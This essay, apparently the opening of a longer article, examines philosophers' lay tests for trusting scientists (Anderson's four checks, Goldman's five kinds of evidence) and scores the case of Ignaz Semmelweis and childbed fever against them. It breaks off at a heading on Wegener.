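# Scientists who were right but would have failed a layperson's tests of trustworthiness

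## The tests a layperson can apply to a scientist

Most people lack the training to check a scientific claim, so they usually decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe. Social epistemologists, philosophers who study how knowledge passes from person to person, have proposed lay tests that a non-expert can run on a scientist without judging the science. These tests may look at degrees, funding, publications or the way a scientist answers critics. But some scientists made claims that their fields rejected and later accepted. The usual examples are Ignaz Semmelweis on childbed fever, Alfred Wegener on continental drift and Barry Marshall on stomach ulcers, and a careful layperson who ran the tests in their day might have distrusted some of them. Whether such tests mislead is now also a question about people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe but have no research career in machine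 learning.

### Two experts who disagree

In the simplest case, two apparently qualified scientists give opposite answers to a question that the listener cannot judge. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem and traced it back to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople necessarily rely on experts blindly, because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman accepted that the reasons are usually out of reach, but replied that a listener can still have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than the other's, much as a juror who did not see the crime can learn which witness was standing near enough to see it.

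Journalists face this problem daily, and *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025), by the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time, opens with a public argument about it. In April 2025 the commentator Douglas Murray, a guest on Joe Rogan's podcast, asked Rogan why he so often invited self-appointed experts. The other guest, the comedian Dave Smith, answered that outsiders had turned out to be right about school closures and the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic when credentialed experts had not. Both examples are contested, but his reply raises a serious general point, that a filter based on credentials excludes some people who are right. How much that matters depends on how often it happens and on how many people who are wrong the filter also excludes.

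### Anderson's four checks

The fullest set of lay tests comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She asked whether citizens can responsibly judge policies that rest on technical science. Her tests assume a reader with a high-school education and access to the Web. The reader assesses a scientist's expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", meaning the scientist's readiness to answer to others who know the subject, and finally checks whether the trustworthy experts agree.

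For expertise she gave a ranking with eight steps, from lowest to highest:

1. Laypeople.
2. People with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in an applied science far from the field in question.
3. Scientists with a PhD in some other field.
4. Scientists with a PhD in some other field but relevant skills, such as a statistician judging how the field uses statistics.
5. Scientists with a PhD in the field.
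6. Scientists active in the field's research, who regularly publish in its peer-reviewed journals (journals that have other specialists vet a paper before they print it).
7. Scientists whose current findings other experts widely recognise and build on. Citation counts, the standing of the journals and major grants are the evidence.
8. Leaders of the field, who have advanced theories that won consensus, opened major lines of research or developed methods that became standard. Office in professional societies, membership of national academies and prizes such as the Nobel are the evidence.

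Anderson held that a scientist's word should count for more at each step up, with the weight rising especially steeply over the top three steps. She regarded people on steps two and three as having little expertise on a highly technical subject such as climate science.

The upper steps of the ranking are hard to reach for anyone who disagrees with their field. Goldman observed that credentials ultimately rest on agreement, because established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the propositions that those authorities think fundamental. Citations and grants depend even more directly on colleagues' opinions. A scientist can climb the ranking on ordinary work and then dissent, but the dissenting work will earn few points until the field accepts it.

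Four things count against a scientist's honesty: a conflict of interest, such as money from someone with a stake in the claim; past scientific dishonesty (plagiarism, faked data, or repeatedly citing research that does not support what the scientist says); misleading statements, such as cherry-picked data and quotations out of context; and persistently misrepresenting opponents or falsely accusing them of dishonesty. On conflicts of interest, Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A scientist who believes that colleagues are burying the truth is likely to accuse them of it, and an outsider at the time may be unable to tell whether the accusation is false.

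The responsibility check starts from the fact that a layperson cannot see whether a scientist ran an experiment properly. What a layperson can see is whether the scientist submits to people who could tell. Anderson called a scientist who keeps making a claim while ignoring expert counterarguments dogmatic, and one who expects belief on say-so while refusing scrutiny arrogant. She listed these signs:

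- Evading peer review. This covers refusing to share data for no good reason, describing methods too vaguely for others to repeat the work, not submitting to peer-reviewed journals, and going to the press or to politicians before making the case to experts.
- "Dialogic irrationality", which means repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation.
- Promoting crackpot theories on other subjects, for example that HIV does not cause AIDS.
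- Choosing the company of crackpots, by publishing their work or by publishing in their venues.

A theory counts as crackpot here only if the general public knows it is baseless. Anderson thought homeopathy might not qualify, since laypeople, unlike scientists, may not recognise it as baseless.

Anderson illustrates dialogic irrationality with an argument about fossils. A person who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist answers with a line of fossils running from the four-legged *Sinonyx* through *Pakicetus*, *Ambulocetus* and several later forms to modern toothed whales, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier then repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that this is no answer. Anderson also imagines the denier objecting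 that *Ambulocetus* and *Rodhocetus* cannot be ancestors of whales because they are reptiles. This is false, but it has the form of a reply, so the denier passes the test.

So the test identifies people who do not engage, but people who engage badly can pass it. Anderson allowed it only where an outsider can verify that a dialogue took place, and scientists do not notice every alternative theory. A dissenter whom everyone ignores therefore cannot fail the test, and neither can those who ignore the dissenter. Where a dialogue did take place, the test applies to the majority's spokesmen as well as to the dissenter.

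### Her two rules for the reader

In Anderson's account, a layperson can check whether experts agree by looking for surveys of the peer-reviewed literature, polls of experts, and reports by leading bodies such as national academies of science. She considers disagreement at the edge of research normal and useful, because a field needs people with different training and hunches to test one another's ideas. Convergence is significant because such varied people have reached it.

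The layperson should therefore suspend judgement until the trustworthy experts reach a consensus, and then accept it, even if a handful of scientists dissent and a few members of the majority have made errors or behaved dishonestly.

Anderson applied the checks to global warming, using Wikipedia articles as they stood in April 2010 and the pages they linked to. A literature survey found that 75% of papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. In a poll, 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly. A petition against the consensus claimed 31,072 signers, of whom 3,697 claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* contacted a sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found only one active researcher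 among them.

This single, favourable case shows that the checks can work quickly when the consensus is sound and its opponents are poorly qualified and evasive. The philosopher Michael Fuerstein objected that other questions are less clear-cut, and Anderson conceded that a similar search on supply-side economics turned up confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus. She blamed experts for failing to inform the public. A more relevant limitation here is that the dissenters in this case were wrong, so it cannot show how the checks treat a dissenter who is right. Under the second rule, the layperson sides against every dissenter once a consensus has formed, whatever the dissenter's credentials or conduct. Anderson could reply that a rule which gives good results over many disputes will still give bad ones in some. That is surely true, but how often it happens is an empirical question.

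### Why Goldman was less optimistic

Ten years before Anderson, Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge between two experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, the judgement of those who rate and certify experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He found problems with all five.

Alvin Goldman thought that a listener who cannot follow the substance of an argument may still notice when one side always has a rebuttal and the other never does, which he called dialectical superiority. Quick, polished answers are a poorer sign of expertise, since people can be coached to give them.

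On agreement, Goldman warned against simply counting heads, and he gave a proof. Suppose that expert X is twice as likely to hold a hypothesis H if it is true as if it is false. Learning X's opinion then doubles the odds on H. A second expert, Y, who is equally good and reaches a view independently, doubles them again. But if Y repeats whatever X believes, Y would have agreed whether H was true or false, and Y's agreement adds nothing. In general Y's vote adds weight only if

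P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A scientist who agrees with a colleague 80% of the time, whether the colleague is right or wrong, adds as little evidence as one who always agrees. A hundred professors who took their view from one eminent teacher may carry little more weight than the teacher alone. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even on Goldman's account, a consensus usually counts for a good deal because scientists have reason to criticise one another, and he thought near-unanimity might well justify a novice in siding with the majority.

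Goldman thought track records may be the best evidence of all. Few people today can say whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. An expert who keeps making such predictions successfully must have some knowledge that others lack. But Goldman, who called his conclusion "decidedly mixed", admitted that a novice will only occasionally know the records of the experts in a dispute. For a dissenter with one big unproved idea, the relevant record may not exist until the dispute is over.

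### Whether laypeople can run the tests

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that these tests are the right ones but that applying them reliably takes the expertise that laypeople lack. For instance, judging whether a consensus is independent enough to trust requires knowing how much deference is normal in that field, which probably differs between glaciology and computational linguistics. In long-running disputes, both sides also have impressive credentials. Campaigners against climate science could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Levy adds that disputes a simple check could settle tend not to last, so the checks help least with those that still trouble the public. His argument is strongest for controversies that have run for decades with organised money on one side. It is weaker against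 modest uses of the tests, such as giving less weight to someone who has never published on the subject, and Levy himself accepts that people use the tests to extend trust they already have.

Keith Raymond Harris (2024) argues in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility* that conduct can mislead laypeople, because people with no expertise often put on a show of open-mindedness and humility while real experts often seem dismissive. In his example of a debate with a flat-Earther, the scientist has to prepare for an unlimited supply of bad arguments and the flat-Earther only for the few standard proofs that the Earth is round, so the scientist may well look worse. Psychologists have run experiments on how people weigh such signs, which is a separate question from whether the signs are reliable.

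Most of these worries concern people who pass the tests and are wrong, such as shills, mimics and smooth debaters. People who fail the tests and are right get less attention. Harris notes that someone without the trappings of expertise may still be an expert, and that favouritism or discrimination can lead to credentials that don't match expertise. Levy allows that outsiders to a field are sometimes more reliable than its experts, though he thinks they are typically far less reliable, and he expects work that contradicts the mainstream to face extra hurdles to publication. If he is right about the hurdles, the publication record will understate the quality of dissenting work, both good and bad.

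### Standing and conduct

Anderson's checks measure both a scientist's standing and their conduct, and a scientist can do well on one and badly on the other. Standing consists of credentials, field of training and recognition by other experts, most of which other people confer. Responsibility is a matter of conduct, and includes submitting to review, sharing data and methods, answering critics and keeping away from known cranks. The honesty check also concerns conduct, but it covers whether scientists mislead people rather than whether they answer to them. An academy member who ignores every refutation passes on standing and fails on responsibility. A chemist with a new theory in geology who publishes the evidence and replies patiently to each critic does the reverse.

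Low standing can result from starting a career in the wrong discipline, or from a field's reluctance to promote those who disagree with it, and the scientist may be able to do little about either. Repeating a refuted claim is a failure of conduct, and it is the scientist's own choice. A layperson could reasonably give conduct more weight than standing if dissenters who turned out to be right mostly failed on standing and behaved well, but not if they failed on conduct too.

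Anderson held that failing to publish in peer-reviewed journals calls into question both a scientist's expertise and their responsibility, whether they never submitted the work or submitted it and had it rejected. So if hostile referees keep a scientist's sound paper out of the journals, the scientist fails both checks.

### How to score a historical case

Here, a dissenter is a scientist or writer who argues against what most experts in a field accept at the time. A dissenter is vindicated if the field later accepts their central claim, even if parts of the theory were wrong. When a dissenter who is right fails a lay test, the result is a false negative, as when a medical test misses a disease the patient has. A false negative does not by itself show that the test is bad, because how much a failed test should lower belief in a dissenter's claim also depends on how often dissenters who are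 wrong fail it.

To find out whether a vindicated dissenter was a false negative, one scores the person as pass, fail or unclear on each of Anderson's four checks: standing, honesty, responsibility and consensus. A dissenter is almost certain to fail the consensus check, since dissenters oppose the majority by definition. They can pass it only if the majority fell short of a real consensus at the time, in which case Anderson advised suspending judgement. They could pass or fail any of the other three.

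A scientist's score can change over time, so it needs a date. A scientist who wins a Nobel Prize for a once-derided idea ranks at the top afterwards, but may have ranked several steps lower when laypeople had to choose whom to trust. The useful date is after the dissenter has made the case in public and the field has had a chance to respond, but before opinion turns. If the scientist's standing changed during the dispute, it is worth scoring the case at more than one date.

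Only what an educated outsider could have known on that date counts as evidence. This includes printed books and journals, newspapers, public lectures, posts held and general reputation. Private letters and notebooks that historians opened later do not count, even if they strongly support the dissenter's case. This restriction guards against hindsight. Anyone who already knows that a scientist was right will be tempted to see stubbornness as courage and a missing proof as a minor detail, which an outsider at the time had no reason to do.

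Applying these tests to earlier scientists also risks anachronism. Anderson wrote for people who could look up a scientist's citation count, and her checks rely on peer-reviewed journals, competitive grants, opinion surveys and the Web. Routine peer review and data sharing in the modern sense did not exist in the 1840s, when Semmelweis worked, or in the 1910s, when Wegener first published on continental drift. Scientists of both periods had other ways of exposing a claim to criticism, so a scorer should judge each man by whether he used the nearest equivalent of his time.

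| Modern sign | Nearest equivalent in the 1840s or 1910s |
|---|---|
| PhD and active publication in the field | A degree or post in the subject, and papers in its journals |
| Citations, grants and prizes | Whether leading figures took up the work, and election to learned societies |
| Submission to peer review | Publishing, or speaking before a learned society, where specialists could reply |
| Sharing data and methods | Printing the figures and describing the procedure fully enough to repeat it |
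| Literature surveys and academy reports | Textbooks, reviews and the printed record of debates |

Two careful scorers could disagree about these substitutions, especially about how much detail on methods a reader of the period would have expected. Cases from the 1980s need less adjustment because journals and their referees were by then much as Anderson describes them.

Many dissenters have claimed that they did submit to criticism but that editors or societies shut them out. Anderson anticipated this claim from climate dissenters. She wrote that if journals were really suppressing sound papers, they should be able to produce a substantial body of rejected work, with the referees' comments and the dissenters' replies. It is fair to ask the same of a nineteenth-century doctor. A doctor who could show a refused manuscript or a cancelled lecture has a case for passing the responsibility test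 despite publishing little, but one who could easily have published and waited years fails that part of it, whatever the merits of the theory.

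## Childbed fever: Ignaz Semmelweis

Ignaz Semmelweis (1818–1865), a Hungarian obstetrician at the Vienna General Hospital, is the best-known doctor who waited years to publish when he could have done so sooner. In 1847 he concluded that doctors were giving their patients childbed fever, an infection that often killed mothers within days of delivery, and that they could prevent it by disinfecting their hands. Most obstetricians rejected this for the rest of his life. Maternity hospitals adopted antisepsis in the 1880s, after doctors had accepted that bacteria cause disease and the surgeon Joseph Lister's methods had spread. The Vienna hospital recorded its births and deaths, so we can still check what Semmelweis had found and how much of it his critics could reasonably doubt.

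### Two clinics and a natural experiment

Vienna's maternity hospital was by far the largest in the world, the medical historian Irvine Loudon notes in a 2013 commentary for the James Lind Library. From October 1840, all the male medical students trained in the first of its two clinics and all the pupil midwives in the second. Which clinic a woman entered depended on when she arrived. Semmelweis explained in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861) that the clinics alternated every 24 hours, changing over at four in the afternoon, except that the first clinic admitted everyone from Friday afternoon to Sunday afternoon. Nobody picked patients for either clinic, so the two groups of women should have been much alike.

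Their chances of survival were very different. From 1840 to 1846, by Loudon's figures, 98.4 mothers died for every 1,000 births in the first clinic and 36.2 in the second, almost all of them from childbed fever. The table gives the yearly rates, worked out again from the births and deaths in Semmelweis's book because some of his printed percentages are wrong. (His six-year average for the second clinic, for example, should be 3.88% and not 3.38%.)

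| Year | First clinic: deaths / births | Rate | Second clinic: deaths / births | Rate | First clinic's rate as a multiple of the second's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 237 / 3,036 | 7.8% | 86 / 2,442 | 3.5% | 2.2 |
| 1842 | 518 / 3,287 | 15.8% | 202 / 2,659 | 7.6% | 2.1 |
| 1843 | 274 / 3,060 | 9.0% | 164 / 2,739 | 6.0% | 1.5 |
| 1844 | 260 / 3,157 | 8.2% | 68 / 2,956 | 2.3% | 3.6 |
| 1845 | 241 / 3,492 | 6.9% | 66 / 3,241 | 2.0% | 3.4 |
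| 1846 | 459 / 4,010 | 11.4% | 105 / 3,754 | 2.8% | 4.1 |
| 1847 (washing from mid-May) | 176 / 3,490 | 5.0% | 32 / 3,306 | 1.0% | 5.2 |
| 1848 | 45 / 3,556 | 1.3% | 43 / 3,219 | 1.3% | 0.9 |

Before 1847, the true gap between the two clinics' death rates was even wider than the recorded one, because in bad months the first clinic sent its sick mothers to the general hospital, which counted their deaths as its own.

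Students in the first clinic began each day by dissecting women who had died of the fever. They then went to the wards, where their training required them to examine women in labour internally. Pupil midwives did not routinely do either. The hospital's older records fit this pattern too. From 1784 to 1822, when the hospital did no routine post-mortems, 12.5 mothers died per 1,000 births. In the next ten years, when a new director, Johann Klein, made post-mortems part of the teaching, 53 mothers died per 1,000 births.

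### The chlorine washings

Semmelweis became Klein's assistant in the first clinic in July 1846. Doctors at the time blamed childbed fever on bad air, the weather, overcrowding or fear. He saw that weather and air should have affected both clinics equally, and that the second clinic was more crowded. He had women in the first clinic deliver on their sides, as the midwives' patients did. He also asked the priest who visited the dying to stop ringing a bell on his way through the wards, but neither change helped.

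In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine whom Semmelweis admired, died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. The findings in his body matched those in mothers who had died of childbed fever, and in their newborn babies. Semmelweis reasoned that it was the same disease and must have the same cause. The knife had carried matter from a corpse into Kolletschka's blood, and the fingers of doctors and students could be carrying it into women in labour. Soap left a smell of corpses on the hands, so he chose a chlorine solution. From the middle of May, everyone entering the labour ward had to wash their hands in it.

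His idea also explained things that had puzzled him. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital seldom fell ill, and nobody had examined them there. Women whose labour lasted more than a day nearly always died in the first clinic, where many people had examined them by then, but not in the second.

In May, 36 of 294 mothers died. Deaths fell to 6 of 268 in June, 3 of 250 in July and 5 of 264 in August, then rose to 12 in September and 11 each in October and November. Semmelweis traced the October deaths to a woman with a discharging cancer of the uterus, who lay in the bed where rounds always began. The examiners washed only with soap after touching her, and 11 of the 12 women then in labour died. He concluded that decaying matter from a living body was as dangerous as matter from a corpse, and he extended the chlorine rule to examinations within the ward. He blamed the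 November deaths on a patient with a suppurating knee, whose discharge he believed had filled the air, and from then on he isolated such cases. Neither patient explains the September deaths.

In 1848, the first full year of handwashing, 1.27% of mothers died in the first clinic and 1.33% in the second. No mothers died in the first clinic in March or August.

### Why the fall looked like normal fluctuation

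Klein and a Professor Levy in Copenhagen both thought that the fall in deaths in 1847 was natural variation (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025, *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*). They had some reason to, because childbed fever came in waves. In 1841 the first clinic's monthly mortality ranged from 0.74% to 22.55%. The hospital as a whole lost 8.1% of its mothers in 1826 and 2.2% in 1827, when nobody was washing in chlorine. The clinic had also once halved its number of medical students, and deaths fell at once, but the benefit was gone three months later.

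The seven months of washing in 1847 were also a poor test. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, point out that mortality from January to March 1847, before any washing, was already between 1% and 3.6%. It averaged a little under 3% in those months, compared with 3.04% from June to December, with washing. The fall looks dramatic only when measured from April and May, when about one mother in six died. The first clinic's mortality was still roughly three times that of the second, which lost about 1% of its mothers that year. The ratio had been about the same in 1844 and 1845. Semmelweis later wrote that his clinic's mortality in these seven months was lower than the second clinic's, but his own totals contradict this.

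Lynøe and colleagues add that a probable misprint hid part of the improvement. Semmelweis's table shows 912 births for February 1847, when 312 is much more likely, and this lowers the calculated mortality before the washings from 7.8% to 5.6%. They think the error strengthened Klein's doubts. This is doubtful, because the error appears in Semmelweis's 1861 book and Klein's clinic kept its own copy of the reports.

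The 1848 figures were much harder to dismiss. Bad weather or a passing epidemic should have affected both clinics, yet the gap between them, which had lasted through good years and bad, vanished in the first full year of washing. Loudon thinks the 42,795 births recorded before 1847 are enough to confidently rule out chance as the reason the clinics differed, and Lynøe and colleagues compute narrow margins of error for each clinic. But these calculations treat every death as a separate event. Outbreaks pass from one mother to the next, so mortality can swing far more widely than the margins suggest. The comparison between the clinics is the better argument because it does not depend on how wide the swings were.

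A sceptic in the spring of 1849 could have noticed that deaths in the first clinic were rising again, from 9 of 403 in January to 20 of 406 in March. Semmelweis still worked there for most of March.

Few people outside Vienna saw the comparison. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had seen the washings begin, was the first to print yearly results. His article of April 1849 gave the first clinic's deaths for 1840 to 1848. He also reported that the hospital had once made the two clinics exchange wards, and that the deaths had moved with the first clinic, which is hard to explain by bad air. In 1850 an editorial writer in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* did not accept his figures as proof, saying that the fall in deaths might have some quite different cause, given the "capricious and singular fluctuations of epidemics".

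### Scoring him at the end of 1849

By the end of 1849, a curious outsider could have heard of the washings from several people other than Semmelweis. Ferdinand von Hebra, a friend who edited the journal of Vienna's medical society, had described them in December 1847 and April 1848. Charles Routh, a former student, had reported them to a London society in November 1848. Wieger's article had appeared, and the physician Josef Skoda had lectured on the discovery to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in October 1849.

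On standing, Semmelweis had a medical degree, training in midwifery, and experience in the right field at the largest hospital of its kind. But his post there was junior, and Klein had refused to renew it in March 1849. He had published no research on obstetrics, and his doctoral thesis was about plants (Schreiner, *Ignaz Semmelweis*, 2020). His dismissal is hard to interpret because he had also supported the revolution of 1848 and taught in the uniform of its student legion, which a 2004 review essay in The New York Review of Books gives as one reason for the anger of senior colleagues. His eminent backers included Skoda and Karl Rokitansky, one of the leading pathologists of the century. Few were obstetricians, although Gustav Michaelis, who ran the maternity hospital in Kiel, had tried the washings and found that they worked. Semmelweis's standing corresponds to roughly the fifth of Anderson's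 eight steps, and a fair score would be unclear.

With one partial exception, the public knew nothing in 1849 that cast doubt on Semmelweis's honesty. Hebra's first editorial said that mortality had fallen from 18% to 2.45%. The 18% covers only April and May 1847, the two worst months of that year, while the 2.45% is an average of three good months and three months with outbreaks. Semmelweis's later table gives 3.1% for the same six months. Anyone with the monthly figures would have called this cherry-picking, but Hebra chose the comparison, and hardly any outsider had those figures.

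Semmelweis did badly at taking public responsibility for his claims. By 1849 he had published nothing under his own name, and he could not blame editors for this, because a friend edited the obvious journal. That year he declined an invitation to present his findings to the medical society and left Skoda to speak for him, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* (Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran, 2025).

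In 1847, however, Semmelweis and his students wrote to leading obstetricians across Europe, describing the method and asking for replies, and Hebra's editorials invited other hospitals to try it. In 1848 the medical faculty accepted Skoda's proposal for a commission to examine the hospital's full records, but Klein protested and the ministry stopped it. In 1849 Semmelweis began experiments on rabbits. He put matter from childbed fever cases into nine animals that had just given birth, and at autopsy seven showed changes like those in mothers who had died of the disease. A second series in 1850, under Professor Brücke, gave mixed results, and Brücke advised him to go back to clinical trials. The experiments were a serious attempt to answer his critics, but he left them unpublished for years, so they could not have reassured a layperson.

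Expert consensus was not clearly against Semmelweis. Most replies to Hebra's editorials were negative, but obstetricians did not agree on a cause themselves, and British doctors already tended to think the disease contagious. A layperson following Anderson would have suspended judgement.

### The open letters, and the score in 1862

Thirteen years later his position had improved in some ways. He had been professor of midwifery in Pest, now part of Budapest, since 1855, and had published several papers from 1858. His book came out in October 1860, dated 1861. It contains 63 tables, and its figures for the years after 1847 are far better evidence against the charge of fluctuation than those of 1847 were. From 1848 to 1859, 3.6% of mothers died in the first clinic and 3.1% in the second, compared with 9.9% and 3.9% in the six years before the washings. Mortality did rise again after he left,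 to 9.1% in 1854. Semmelweis suspected that his successors, who opposed his theory, let students neglect the washing.

The book drew harsh reviews, and in 1861 and 1862 Semmelweis published open letters to professors of midwifery. Sinclair prints long extracts in English in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909). Semmelweis told Joseph Späth of Vienna that, by his calculation, at least 1,924 women had died of avoidable infection in the two clinics between 1849 and 1858. He wrote, "In this massacre you, Herr Professor, have participated." He also wrote to Friedrich Scanzoni of Würzburg, who taught that childbed fever came from epidemic influences in the air. If Scanzoni went on teaching this, Semmelweis wrote, "I denounce you before God and the world as a murderer", and history would be right to remember him as a "medical Nero". In 1862 he told all professors of midwifery that he had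 found "the only eternally true cause" of the disease. In a letter quoted by Schreiner, he said that if he had the power he would rather remove every professor who believed in epidemics than let more mothers die.

Most readers would think a crank wrote this, though the letters look somewhat better in full. In the German text of *Die offenen Briefe an Professoren der Geburtshilfe*, Semmelweis threatens Scanzoni after asking him to state publicly why he thinks the theory is false, promising a public answer, and noting that his own book had already spent 103 pages on Scanzoni's arguments. Semmelweis also took some of the blame, telling Späth that thousands of mothers and babies who had died since 1847 would have lived if he, Semmelweis, had not remained silent. Sinclair defended the tone by arguing that opponents had ignored or misrepresented the book for over a year, and that writers turned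 to open letters when polite forms had failed.

Anderson does not count insults as a sign of irresponsibility, and by 1862 Semmelweis had printed his evidence and answered his critics at length. His absolute certainty sounds dogmatic, but he did not ignore counterarguments. A strict scorer might therefore fail him on responsibility in 1849 and pass him in 1862, while an ordinary reader who had seen the letters might do the opposite. His honesty also becomes harder to assess. Loudon, a severe judge, thinks Semmelweis was capable of distorting other people's views when it suited him, but his own views were also distorted. Eduard von Siebold, a professor in Göttingen and an old friend, had described Semmelweis's theory as one of infection from corpses alone. Semmelweis correctly protested that the first published account had already included the cancer patient and the patient with the diseased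 knee.

By then, according to a commentator whom Sinclair cites, an article hostile to Semmelweis reflected the opinion of the great majority of specialists. Siebold could also point to the Academy of Medicine in Paris, which had ruled against the theory.

| Check | End of 1849 | 1862 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Unclear: right training and eminent friends, but a junior post, now lost, and no papers in the field | Pass: a professor with papers and a treatise, though few specialists built on them |
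| Honesty | Pass, apart from an ally's misleading averages | Unclear: extreme accusations and one false claim about his own 1847 figures |
| Responsibility | Fail: nothing in print under his own name, and a refused invitation to speak | Unclear: full data and long replies, but after a delay of 13 years and with claims of total certainty |
| Consensus | Unclear: mostly negative replies, no agreed cause | Fail |

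A careful layperson would have had grounds not to believe Semmelweis both in 1849 and in 1862, so he counts as a false negative. In 1849 the reason was his silence, and by 1862 it was mainly that most specialists disagreed with him.

### Why the profession rejected him

How strongly this case counts against the lay tests depends partly on why the experts rejected Semmelweis's ideas. If they had a fair scientific objection, a layperson who deferred to them in 1849 was following good advice that turned out to be wrong. If they were protecting their reputations, their agreement was much weaker evidence against him. Scholars disagree about which explanation is right.

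Philosophers of science have long used Semmelweis as a model of good reasoning, which makes his rejection puzzling. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that he reasoned less well than they supposed, which would explain the rejection. Kadar and Croft dispute her suggestion that colleagues distrusted him because he had twice before announced that he knew the only cause. They reply that he never published those earlier versions, and that both Hebra's first editorial and Wieger's article mentioned sources other than corpses. The documents support them on this point. Other faults in his reasoning are real, including the false comparison for 1847 and the leap from one hospital's statistics to a single cause for every case in history. But Scholl (2013), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, credits him with several sound ways of inferring causes,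 and his comparison of the clinics was surely one.

Kadar and Croft think the main objection to Semmelweis was that the washings had not been shown to cause the improvement. The objection is explicit in the Paris editorial, and they also find it in Austrian records of Klein's views. Heinrich Schwartz, a young doctor who sympathised with Semmelweis, accepted it too. He described the washings to Michaelis in December 1847 and wrote that one could not yet say with certainty that they had caused the improvement, only that it had followed them. On this reading, Semmelweis turned to rabbits instead of publishing because he wanted proof of cause. That makes his early silence look more responsible, but it does not explain the eight years between the end of the experiments in 1850 and his first papers. The objection was a good one against the results of 1847 but weaker against those of 1848, especially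 for anyone who had also read about the exchange of wards.

Lynøe and colleagues put more weight on timing and rank. They think Hebra did his friend Semmelweis a disservice by publishing in December 1847, when the trial was half finished and the autumn outbreaks had raised the average death rate, and by inviting the heads of Europe's maternity hospitals to comment. After a full year, they argue, the fall in deaths would have been unmistakable. They also argue that eminence counted where evidence should have. Accepting the washings meant admitting that doctors had killed thousands of women and that midwives were safer. The argument about rank is plausible and would help to explain why Klein blocked the commission. The argument about timing has a gap. Lynøe and colleagues say that the 1848 results stayed unpublished until 1861, but Wieger had printed them for the first clinic in April 1849,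 and the Paris editorial rejected them anyway.

Another popular explanation is that Semmelweis was impossible to deal with. The surgeon and historian Sherwin Nuland argued from 1979 that Semmelweis destroyed himself through arrogance and a refusal to publish, and Loudon calls him dogmatic and intolerant of the slightest criticism. Kadar (2019), in *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis*, calls this account a myth of the last forty years and attributes the rejection to the theory's conflict with every existing explanation of the disease. The dates support Kadar for the early period, since Levy, Klein and the Paris editorial had all rejected the evidence by 1850, more than ten years before the abusive letters. Loudon thinks that when Semmelweis wrote his book, he was probably already in the early stages of the mental illness that took him to an asylum, where he died in 1865.

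Semmelweis's tone probably did some harm at the end. Siebold wrote in 1861 that the idea had a good core and that the washings had their place, but he regretted Semmelweis's unrestrained attacks on anyone who even doubted it.

These explanations are compatible, and they may apply to different years. The doubts of 1847 and 1848 were mostly reasonable. By 1861 the figures covered twelve more years, and the opposition had become harder to defend. Sinclair writes that the younger men in that later majority swore by whatever the leading authorities said. If so, their agreement added little evidence, as Goldman warned, but a layperson counting experts in 1862 could not easily have known this.

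### What he got wrong

Semmelweis held that decaying animal matter caused every case of childbed fever. He thought that hands, instruments or bedding usually carried it into the mother's body, but that it occasionally formed there. The disease is actually caused by bacteria. Corpses and wounds were dangerous because they carried bacteria, which can also come from a person with no decaying tissue. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* calls his "cadaver particles" a pretty accurate placeholder for bacteria, which is generous but fair as far as hand-washing is concerned.

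Levy objected that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not be enough to kill a patient. This was a sensible objection to Semmelweis's theory, which mistakenly blamed decaying matter. He could not answer it because he did not know that the cause was bacteria, which multiply. His central claim, that doctors' hands carried the disease and that disinfection prevented it, was later accepted, so he counts as vindicated even though most of the credit went to Lister and the germ theory.

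### Oliver Wendell Holmes

Four years before Semmelweis introduced hand washing, the Boston physician Oliver Wendell Holmes published an essay, *The Contagiousness of Puerperal Fever* (1843), which argued that doctors and midwives carried the disease from one mother to the next. Holmes had a Harvard medical degree, had already been a professor of anatomy, and put his case promptly in a medical journal. He would easily have passed a layperson's tests of standing and responsibility, but obstetricians attacked him too. Schreiner says that he met the same enmity as Semmelweis. Charles Meigs, a leading obstetrician in Philadelphia, was one of the fiercest opponents of contagion. In a passage quoted by Ravel and colleagues, he asked how a contagion could strike only women who were pregnant or had just given birth. Semmelweis had an answer in the death of Kolletschka, a man who had caught the same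 disease from a knife.

The comparison with Holmes suggests that good standing and prompt publication did not protect anyone who told obstetricians that they were infecting their patients. It is only one comparison, between two countries with different medical professions, and Holmes did not lose his career as Semmelweis did. A layperson might have reached the right practical conclusion without trusting Semmelweis, because Holmes was saying something close to it, as the Aberdeen doctor Alexander Gordon had in 1795. But Holmes and Gordon relied on reports of which patients had fallen ill under whose care. Semmelweis, who scores worse on the lay tests, could compare two clinics that each had thousands of births a year.

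## Continental drift: Alfred Wegener

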